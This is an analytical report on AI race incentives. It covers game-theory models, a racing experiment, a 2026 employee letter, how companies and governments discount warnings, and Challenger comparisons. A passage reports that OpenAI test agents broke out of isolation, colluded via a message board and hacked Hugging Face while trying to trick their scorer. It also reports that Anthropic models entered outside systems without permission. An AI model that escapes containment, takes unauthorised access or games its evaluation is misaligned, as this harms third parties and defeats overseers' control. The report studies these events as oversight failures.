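The result depends on each team choosing its safety level once. In two models by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, firms can watch each other and respond, and this openness usually helps. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms push a technology forward until they decide to stop for good. The danger comes from developing the technology, so a firm that stops can keep earning money from what it has built. When the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop as long as the other does too. If each can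 immediately see the other's actions, the first firm to stop can rely on its rival to follow, because the rival no longer has a reason to continue. Both stop by a predictable point.

If a firm learns too slowly that its rival has stopped, racing forever can become an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain. If trust is so low that each firm thinks its rival is quite likely to be a "crazy type" that will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, both immediate stopping and endless racing are possible, and somewhat faster detection can do harm because each firm is then tempted to wait for confirmation that the other has stopped instead of stopping first.

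In the second model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can slow down, pause and start again. Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety research advances at a steady rate and that the danger begins when the most capable AI system gets ahead of it. If racing would make both firms' profits grow by 20% a year, and safety research advances half as fast as racing firms do, then firms that kept pace with the research would see their profits grow by 10% a year. Counting only their own lost profits, both firms do better by keeping pace if racing brings a risk of disaster equivalent to more than about 10% a year.

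At low levels of risk, racing is an equilibrium but restraint is not. In a middle range both are equilibria, so what happens depends on what each company expects of the other. At high levels racing is no longer an equilibrium. A warning is therefore more useful here than it was to Alder and Birch, because a briefing that raises companies' risk estimates from the low range into the middle one makes mutual restraint possible, although the companies also need a reason to expect it from each other.

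Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can build better models internally for some time before its rival notices. To sustain restraint, it is more useful for rivals to know whether a competitor has really paused, including in its internal work, than to know which of them is ahead.

### The number of competitors

Researchers have reached different conclusions about whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that they do. In their model, dividing a fixed amount of resources among more firms leads the industry to spend more on speed and less on safety. Polborn, one of those colleagues, had found the opposite a year earlier. In his model, competition is most reckless between two players, because with more rivals a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins. Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams increase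 the danger in most cases, but can reduce it if skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability.

These disagreements come from different assumptions about what a new competitor changes. A briefing that recommends mergers as a safety measure should therefore explain how companies would behave differently if there were fewer of them. Restricting firms' resources can also increase the risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but whether this makes it more dangerous depends on the number of firms. When there are few, extra resources can make the outcome safer, because a firm can spend more on safety without falling behind.

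### How much of the danger comes from the prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to separate the reasons companies race. In Gan's model, three companies go through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any one company ruins all three.

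Gan asks how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the risk for a company to accept it. If the three companies followed a common rule that maximised their joint profits, they would benefit from delaying as long as each month cut the cumulative risk by at least 0.25%, which is the cost of receiving profits a month later. A company deciding for itself would require a cut of 8.3%. Of this, 0.25 points again come from the later profits. Another 0.5 points arise because the company counts only its own third of the danger that its speed adds and ignores its rivals' losses. The remaining 7.5 points come from competition for the commercial prize.

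In the main version of the model, racing companies get through the takeoff period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared rule lengthens the period to 69 months and cuts the chance to 6%. Gan estimates how much of this gap the contest explains by removing the causes in turn, and the result depends on the order. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap. Removing the contest after making each company count all the danger it creates closes only 39%. The average of the two is 65%, but it falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%.

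These percentages are illustrative. Gan assumed that racing companies put half of their computing power into capability research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The contest therefore accounts for whatever the other causes do not explain. The 75% and the 18 months are judgements rather than measurements, and come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also leaves out harm to everyone except the companies, which is the largest part of the externality in a real catastrophe.

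A company that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a rule for all three companies would. If one company slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a reduction only 27% as large as the common rule would bring. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors were more hopeful in a piece for UChicago Harris, arguing that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. Gan finds that this depends on the size of the prize. When the prize is small compared with what companies keep even if they lose, rivals may respond to slight restraint by speeding up. A chief executive who slows down alone may therefore do some good, but should not expect rivals to slow down as much.

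Competition also offsets much of the benefit of safety spending. In Gan's model, when every company raises its safety spending from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the companies race harder, and the risk falls only from 75% to 54%. If a rule on speed bound every company, the same spending would reduce the risk to 4%. Gan therefore expects the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed, to have little effect on the race.

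### Races between states

States also offset safety improvements by taking more risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, models two states that each decide whether to use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. Using a more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning the race, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the rival as well. Making the technology somewhat safer can increase the total danger, because it encourages states to use a more powerful version than they otherwise would. Beyond a certain level of safety, further improvements do reduce the danger.

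In Stafford and colleagues' model, the most dangerous state is often one slightly behind the leader. A state far behind has little to gain from cutting corners, since it would probably lose anyway. A capable state just behind a bitter enemy can still win if it takes risks, and the leader may take more risks in response. They suggest that Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to get a new weapon before the United States, while Russia might. The danger to both sides can therefore fall when a hostile state catches up. This complicates the common argument that a country is safest with a commanding lead, although a lead large enough to discourage the other side would also reduce the risk.

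Governments have gone ahead with a known catastrophic risk before. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller realised that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere or the oceans. Polborn quotes Arthur Compton, a leader of the American bomb project, who wrote that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the end of mankind. Compton later said he would stop the project if the chance was more than about three in a million. Calculations put the chance slightly lower, and the work continued.

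Polborn considers such precision a fantasy, because the main danger was that the physicists had chosen the wrong model. They did use the wrong model for a later hydrogen bomb test, which released two and a half times the energy they had predicted. The story is useful for a minister because it shows that fear of a German bomb affected the decision and also gave the scientists a reason to accept a calculation that nobody could check.

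### What people do in an experimental race

The models assume that companies calculate what is best for them. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people actually behave. They paired participants online and asked each to run a company. Each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units of the game's currency.

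Only the winner, or both players if they tied, risked losing everything. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which a player had chosen unsafe development. For a player who chose it every round, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. The main analysis covered 338 participants.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and neither held. They expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. They also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, to predict their choices, but it did not. Participants often chose unsafe development even in the 90% version, where a player who did so every time would win the race and then probably lose everything. This suggests that giving people a higher risk figure may not be enough to change their behaviour.

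When the researchers looked for other patterns, the clearest was that players copied their rivals. In one of the main analyses, the odds of an unsafe choice were more than twice as high when the other player had just made one. Players who were behind also seemed to take more risks, which is the claim in the paper's title, but the evidence for this is much weaker. In the most detailed analysis, the effect of race position applied when both players had just played safe, and it was statistically significant only after the researchers accounted for each player's first move. In a simpler analysis, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

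Since Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns only after their predictions had failed, another experiment should test them before a briefing treats them as established. The analysis they had planned also showed a weaker effect of copying, just short of the usual standard for significance. They added the 10% version later, and their paper contradicts itself about the results. A caption reports less unsafe play in that version than in the riskier ones, but the statistics point to more.

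Every version of the game had a rival and a prize, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without competition. The danger also fell only on the player who took the risk. The participants had no shareholders, engineers or regulators, and none was deciding whether to release a real system. The experiment supports the modest claim that ordinary people in a race may respond more to their rival's last move than to a large change in their own risk.

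### Whether companies already have enough to lose

An executive may object that these models exaggerate, because a company that causes a disaster faces lawsuits, loses customers and endangers its own staff. These costs are real, and the game includes them in the 200 million dollars that Alder loses in an accident. But at a risk of 10%, Alder would have to lose more than 400 million dollars in an accident before it preferred to be careful. A briefer can ask a real company how large its loss would have to be before it preferred to be careful, and whether it could actually pay that much.

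Making a company pay for all the harm it causes can also make it too cautious. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) starts with a single company that can release an AI system now or test it first. The company does not pay for all the harm it might cause, but it does not receive all the benefit either, because customers value the product at more than they pay for it. Suppose that customers gain three dollars for every dollar of profit. The company then receives a quarter of the total benefit, so its incentives match society's if it pays for a quarter of the harm.

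Choi and colleagues find that competition can lead two firms to release too early, even under liability that would lead a single firm to release at the right time, because the first to enter the market keeps a larger share of it. A firm may also rush only because it expects its rival to. Tan's *The Suicide Region* studies the race between the United States and China and concludes that it stops only if the competitors themselves bear the losses from ruin.

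The prospect of being harmed by a catastrophe only partly restrains companies from racing. In Gan's model, a catastrophe ruins every company, and they still race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, fear of losing future profits lets firms hold back, as long as the danger is high and each can see what the other is doing. Warning companies about their own losses is therefore a better argument when they can check on each other.

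Competition can also make AI safer, because customers may abandon a company after an accident, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue happened with self-driving cars. This pressure is weaker when customers can't tell which product failed, when one company's accident damages the whole industry's reputation, or when the accident harms people who aren't customers.

Competition can even lead firms to delay a release. In the model by Choi and colleagues, releasing a product shows everyone whether it is safe. If two firms' systems are similar and tests before release are unreliable, each firm would like the other to go first. Neither may then release anything, even though their joint profits would be higher if both did. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, but it may benefit the public. They find that when a disaster would do enough harm to society, it is generally best if both firms hold back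 at first. Their model also assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further harm, which is reasonable for a faulty chatbot but not for an AI system that has escaped human control.

In theory, sharing research could remove the incentive to race altogether. Gan calculates that if every company published its findings about capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, companies would withhold some findings, and foreign rivals would read the ones they published.

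### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted to make a slowdown possible in case it became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), but did not ask for an immediate one.

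The signatories knew the technology well, and some were very senior. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 of them a few days later, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter within a day. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described growing agreement among developers that progress might soon have to slow, but that no company could risk slowing down alone.

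Fudenberg and Koh recall that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so", he replied. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that this would be better for the world, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Neither would have learned much from a briefing on the dangers of AI, but both needed a way to check that their rivals had slowed down.

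The letter is good evidence that many insiders see the danger and want help with it, but weaker evidence that their companies cannot slow down alone, because a company has an interest in saying so. Critics also warn that government intervention could protect established companies from new competitors. Bueno de Mesquita gives a less cynical reason for companies to ask for regulation. He argues that rules for everyone would relieve each company of the pressure to sacrifice safety.

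Signing or endorsing a letter requires little sacrifice from a company. A company would give a stronger sign that it takes the risk seriously if it gave up some of its lead before its rivals agreed to do the same, and let outsiders verify this. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to help build the next one is a small example of giving up some lead without waiting for rivals to agree.

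## How warnings are discounted inside AI companies

Competitive pressure also affects how managers respond to bad news from their own staff. The best-documented case is at OpenAI, whose AI agents broke into Hugging Face during testing in July 2026. Staff had seen signs of trouble several times in the preceding months, but the testing continued.

### What OpenAI's staff saw and decided

Months before the attack, two employees warned executives by email that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The newspaper's reporters saw the messages, but the claim that OpenAI then added no security protocols comes from the employees, who spoke anonymously.

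OpenAI meant to keep the agents in these tests away from the internet and from each other. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the rest of the sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What people saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the message board |
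| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a test in which agents were using a message board and OpenAI's internal network | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of a shared system, which had crashed | Staff took it offline and closed the holes they knew of, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Nobody at OpenAI noticed the attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July |
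| 19–21 July | Another alert led OpenAI to its own agents | OpenAI stopped the tests, told Hugging Face and made its role public |

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scorer. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but wrongly believed the scorer would check how they got them. The attack did not improve their scores.

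The investigators could not judge whether OpenAI had mishandled the warnings, because their agreement with the company excluded its safeguards and the quality of its response from the investigation (Greenblatt, 2026, summarizing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

OpenAI comes close to conceding the two employees' point in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company says it had software to monitor its models' written reasoning but did not run it on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the attack. OpenAI also estimates that the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

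Employees had raised other security concerns for years. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, cites five people who said that staff had taken concerns to OpenAI's leaders and board, beginning before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the programme was working. These warnings were about spies and thieves, so they did not predict the July attack, but they do suggest that the two emails were not an isolated case.

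### What OpenAI did afterwards

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", meaning a real but limited accident that shows a larger one is possible. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI also made clearer rules about who can stop a test. It expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false. Under this rule, the on-call staff of 27 June would have needed a reason to let the test continue.

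In early August OpenAI also slowed the release of a new model, Astra, because of its hacking ability. Astra had played no part in the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that the model had reached the "critical" level in its risk policy and needed stronger safeguards. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that two days later, less than a month after announcing the delay, OpenAI released Astra to a limited group of organisations. It promised the model to paying customers within days but kept the strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), welcomed the pause and argued that what matters is whether a company takes enough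 time to meet a reasonable safety standard.

In October, three safety employees who had just been fired by OpenAI said the company had punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the three had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation.

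California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it had ignored warning signs and misled the public. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had published only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

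### Deadlines and the burden of proof

Once a release date is set, going ahead becomes the default. Anyone worried about the system then has to show that it is dangerous, usually with little time and incomplete evidence.

The best-known example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. On the evening before its launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching in cold weather because they feared that the rubber seals in the boosters would stiffen and let hot gas escape. Managers at NASA challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Robert Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, told the official inquiry that his team had always had to show that it was ready to fly, but that evening they were trying to prove that the boosters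 would fail and were unable to do so.

Merrow, an invented company, should delay if the chance of an accident is above 2%, given all the damage an accident would do. If its managers will delay only when an engineer shows that an accident is more likely than not, they raise that threshold to 50%. They will then go ahead even when an engineer correctly puts the chance at 5%, though they should wait.

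OpenAI's executives replied to the two employees about the schedule. In the reported exchange, they did not address whether the models were safe to test without more monitoring. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had already complained in 2025 that the company was leaning towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). In its own lawsuit, Florida similarly alleges that OpenAI evaluated its GPT-4o model in a week and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally overruled safety staff who wanted longer, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*.

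A release deadline can't directly explain why the model that did most of the damage in July went unmonitored, because that model was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A deadline could still have hurried OpenAI's testing in general.

### Motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning means giving evidence more weight when its conclusion is welcome. A manager who wants to release a model may accept a good safety result after a quick look but send a bad one back to be checked again. The manager need not be lying, and may not notice that they are treating the two results differently.

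In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), the economist Linda Babcock and colleagues showed that having a side changes how people read evidence. They gave pairs of people the same papers from a real injury case, made one the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and paid them for accurately predicting what a judge had awarded. Plaintiffs still predicted higher awards than defendants did, and the gap was more than twice as large when people learned their role before reading the papers. A company can use this finding by having people with no stake in the release date read the test results first.

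Motivated reasoning is hard to identify in OpenAI's record because the public evidence shows what executives decided but little of what they believed. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". If he is right, they may understand the danger well and accept it, which would be risk tolerance rather than motivated reasoning. Independent researchers who reported security flaws in OpenAI's systems provide slightly better evidence. They told The New York Times that the company at first disregarded them, and since a bug report does not obviously threaten a release, pressure to move fast may not explain why. However, an overworked security team might also have disregarded them.

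### Normalisation of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that the managers who approved the space shuttle's launch had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. She describes the normalisation of deviance, in which an organisation comes to treat a repeated departure from its safety rules as normal because nothing bad has followed.

The space shuttle's booster seals were not meant to erode, but engineers found erosion after the second flight, in 1981. They analysed it, concluded that there was enough margin and recommended flying again. When the damage recurred, they had a precedent, and each safe return seemed to support their analysis. They widened the range of damage they considered acceptable several times, following official procedures.

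The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the inquiry, gave an example of the reasoning this produced. Hot gas had burned a third of the way through a seal, and NASA called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared the seal to a bridge beam cracked a third of the way through. The designer never meant the beam to crack, so the crack shows that something is wrong, however much of the beam remains.

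OpenAI's agents broke the rules of their isolation in May, June and early July. AI models had also cheated before. OpenAI notes that most such cheats are simple shortcuts, like finding an answer on a public website, and staff who had seen many of these may have treated the message board as another one. This could be why the on-call staff let the test run on 27 June, though OpenAI has not published their reasons.

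Still, six weeks is a short time for a habit to form, and normalisation requires the same people to see the departures and get used to them. The leaders who dealt with the July crash did not know about the message board, and a company fixes that problem differently, by making sure that reports reach the people who need them. The decision to leave monitoring off these tests fits Vaughan's account better, if OpenAI had long been running similar tests unmonitored without trouble.

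### Near misses that look like successes

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked students and NASA staff to rate the manager of an invented space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or had a problem that only luck kept from ruining it. People rated the lucky manager much like the successful one, and well above the one whose mission failed.

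In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley asked people to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm, and told everyone the same probability of damage. Participants who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive on. The earlier storms gave them no reason to change the probability they had been given, but it felt lower to them. No real rover was at stake, so the size of the effect in a real company is uncertain.

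Suppose Merrow's agent tries to cut power to a hospital in 20 of its 1,000 test runs, and a human operator stops it every time. A manager may conclude that the operators are reliable, but operators who catch only 95% of such errors would still have a 36% chance of catching all 20. At that rate, the agent would cause about one accident per 1,000 runs, or 1,000 in its first million. A report that records only "no accidents" leaves out the 20 near misses, which are Merrow's best evidence about the danger.

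The crash on 4 July was a near miss for everyone outside OpenAI. Staff repaired the damage within two days, and testing resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents were reaching the internet again by a route nobody at OpenAI knew about. The repair showed that the security team could close the holes it had found, but revealed little about how many more there were or how hard the agents would look for them.

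In later experiments, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people became more cautious when a near miss was described as a disaster that almost happened, and less cautious when it was described as one that someone had avoided.

### News that softens on its way up

Feynman found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, or about 1 in 68 flights.

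Feynman offered two explanations. The managers may have wanted to assure the government that NASA was nearly perfect, to keep its funding. Or they may have sincerely believed their own risk estimate, which would show an "almost incredible lack of communication" with their engineers.

A warning can weaken as it is passed up a company, even if nobody lies. A Merrow engineer might write that the chance of an accident is about 5% and that nobody has tested the agent in a storm. The team's leader tells a vice-president that the risk is in single digits and some weather testing is outstanding. The vice-president tells the board that the risk is low and the remaining tests are on track. Each of them could defend what they said, but the board hasn't been told the 5% estimate or that the agent is untested in storms. People also dislike delivering bad news. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham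 Tesser showed in 1970 that people were more willing to pass on good news than bad, even to a stranger.

OpenAI's message board is a clear example of information not reaching decision-makers. One team saw it in late May, and responders found one again on 27 June, but on 5 July the leaders of the response still did not know that it existed or why it was important.

Fear of punishment can make staff soften a warning further. The three employees OpenAI dismissed said their firings could have a "chilling" effect on colleagues (Dent, 2026, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). The firings could have this effect even if OpenAI had good reasons for them, because colleagues saw only that people who had investigated the attack lost their jobs.

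Outsiders feel a milder form of the same pressure. Wijk and colleagues disclose that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this worry affected judgement calls as they drafted and edited their account. OpenAI also gave them feedback on emphasis and tone, but they stand by their conclusions. A board reading any report on its own company should ask what its authors softened.

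### Where the Challenger comparison fails

Both organisations had a schedule to keep, and in both some technical staff saw a problem that the people in charge did not act on. But Vaughan shows that the Challenger engineers had themselves approved flights with damaged seals for years. At OpenAI, on-call staff made the decision of 27 June, and no executive is known to have taken part. Neither case fits the popular version of the Challenger story, in which wise engineers warn reckless managers.

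Thiokol's engineers also had much better data. They could examine the seals after each flight and compare the damage with the temperature at launch. The main booster joints had shown damage on all four earlier flights that took off below 65°F (18°C), but on only three of the 19 warmer ones. The engineers did not present it that clearly on the night. An AI company may have no such record, since each new model can behave differently from the last. This makes warnings harder to prove and a clean record less reassuring.

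Managers at AI companies may worry more than engineers about the largest AI risks, the reverse of what Feynman found at NASA. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, gives a much higher chance than the typical AI researcher does that AI will destroy humanity. So a briefer should not assume that the most worried people in an AI company are junior. Softened reports are more likely to mislead executives about particular tests and incidents, which they do not see for themselves.

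Unlike shuttle crews, who knew that spaceflight was dangerous and chose to go, Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests.

### Whether the warnings deserved more attention

After an accident, journalists and investigators look for people who predicted it, and in a large company they will usually find some. Nobody has published a count of the warnings at OpenAI that turned out to be false alarms. Without one, it is impossible to tell from the two emails whether executives were ignoring good advice or correctly dismissing many false alarms.

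Some warnings do not come true. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. It released the model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may still have been sensible given what OpenAI knew at the start.

California calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, but hindsight makes most events look foreseeable. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1975) gave people an account of an obscure nineteenth-century war and told some of them how it had ended. Those who were told judged that outcome to have been more likely from the start than the others did. It is fairer to judge OpenAI's staff by what they could have known at the time. By that standard the emails are moderately strong evidence, because they identified a specific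 missing safeguard that OpenAI later found would probably have raised the alarm in time. The decision of 27 June looks worse, since responders had already traced the activity to the test.

Even a high rate of false alarms would not justify ignoring warnings. Suppose Merrow's staff raise 50 warnings a year and only one is real, but that one would lead to an accident costing 20 billion dollars. Delaying a release for every warning, at 400 million dollars each, would also cost 20 billion, so the company would gain nothing. Investigating every warning, at a million dollars each, would cost 50 million, which would be well worth it if the investigations usually found the real one. OpenAI's executives may have been right not to stop testing when they received the emails, but the reported reply does not mention an investigation.

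Other developers' agents have misbehaved too, including the four Anthropic models that got into other organisations' systems without permission. This supports OpenAI's complaint that it has been singled out, though a problem known across the industry is also easier to foresee. These incidents do not show that Anthropic's managers dismissed warnings beforehand. Almost all the evidence of ignored warnings concerns OpenAI, perhaps because OpenAI is worse at listening to them, or because more of its current and former staff have talked to reporters.

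### Signs that a board can look for

Directors seldom see the original warnings, so they have to look for signs of how managers handled them. None of these signs proves that managers are discounting warnings, but each is a good reason to ask for the documents.

- Managers answer a warning about danger with a date. The board can pick ten warnings from the past year at random and read the replies. Each should state what someone checked and what they found.
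- No warning has ever delayed anything. If one warning in 20 deserved a delay, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing 60 in a row that did not.
- Tests keep running under a "temporary" exemption from a safety rule. Exemptions should expire, and someone outside the project should have to renew them.
- Estimates get lower as they go up. Directors can repeat Feynman's exercise by asking engineers and their managers to write down the chance of a serious accident separately, without seeing each other's answers.
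- Incident reports record that the damage was contained but leave out what would have happened if the last safeguard had failed, or who had seen the problem earlier.
- Outsiders find the company's accidents first. Hugging Face announced the break-in three days before OpenAI's own alert.
- The people who raise concerns keep leaving. Axios listed four senior safety and ethics staff who had recently left OpenAI by mid-August 2026. People change jobs for many reasons, so the board should interview them itself, and have someone independent review any dismissal of safety staff before it takes effect.
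- The board hears no warnings at all. In a company that builds and tests new AI models every few months, this more likely means that managers are stopping them than that nobody is worried.

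## How governments come to discount the risk

Governments mostly do not build frontier models, so ministers hear about the danger second-hand, from companies, officials, lobbyists and the news. They may give it too little weight because they fear a rival country, because a company has not told them about an incident, because they put the next election first, or because the evidence contradicts what they already believe. Some understand the danger and go ahead for other reasons.

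### Fear of a rival state

On 13 September 2026, the day after the heads of the biggest AI companies endorsed slower development, a reporter in Ireland asked US President Donald Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump conceded that "we can put guardrails", but complained that people were "bringing up things that won't happen". He worried about losing America's lead over China and thought winning would help address the risks, according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026).

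A day later Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world or destroying humanity "a HOAX". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he also saw a conspiracy against AI and data centres that pleased only China, and thought the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

Trump claimed both that the catastrophe will not happen and that restraint would hand the lead to China. A politician who believes the second claim has a reason to welcome the first, because a country in no danger never has to choose between its safety and its lead. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) lists other things that drew Trump to AI, including a booming stock market, the construction of data centres and an expert class telling him no.

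Trump's tone softened over the next two months. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that on 24 September, before meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, he still wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said China did too. In an interview broadcast in November, CBS asked him whether the United States should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that he called the dangers manageable and said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as regulation did not leave the country in "a deep second position".

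On 19 November Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in China that AI's risks needed careful management but that the United States would resist measures that stifled the technology, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control. A day later, *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026), from the small news site News Made Clear, reported that Trump said both leaders wanted to cooperate on safety rules.

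The CBS interview is the most revealing of these because Trump, asked to weigh the lead against the danger, avoided the choice by calling the danger manageable. In September, a briefer would have had to persuade him that the danger existed, but by November it would have made more sense to ask who was managing it, and how.

His argument depends partly on the claim, which he made to CBS, that China had no such restrictions. But since 2023, Chinese rules have required companies to pass a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public. These rules mainly target political content, so they may do little to prevent accidents. Still, a minister who believes that China has no rules will overestimate how much American rules would disadvantage American companies against Chinese ones.

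China's intentions are harder to check. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that the United States should avoid provoking it. The paper notes that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence first. Days before Trump spoke in China, his government moved to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips in several other countries (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, 2026). Chinese officials could easily read such steps as proof of a race, whatever they had planned before.

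Governments have overestimated rivals before. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful and that the United States was well ahead. A rival's AI is even easier to overestimate because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count it like planes or missiles.

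Trump's posts are also an imperfect guide to what his government believes. His officials had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to restrict models with dangerous hacking abilities, so some officials evidently took at least that danger seriously.

### The White House accord

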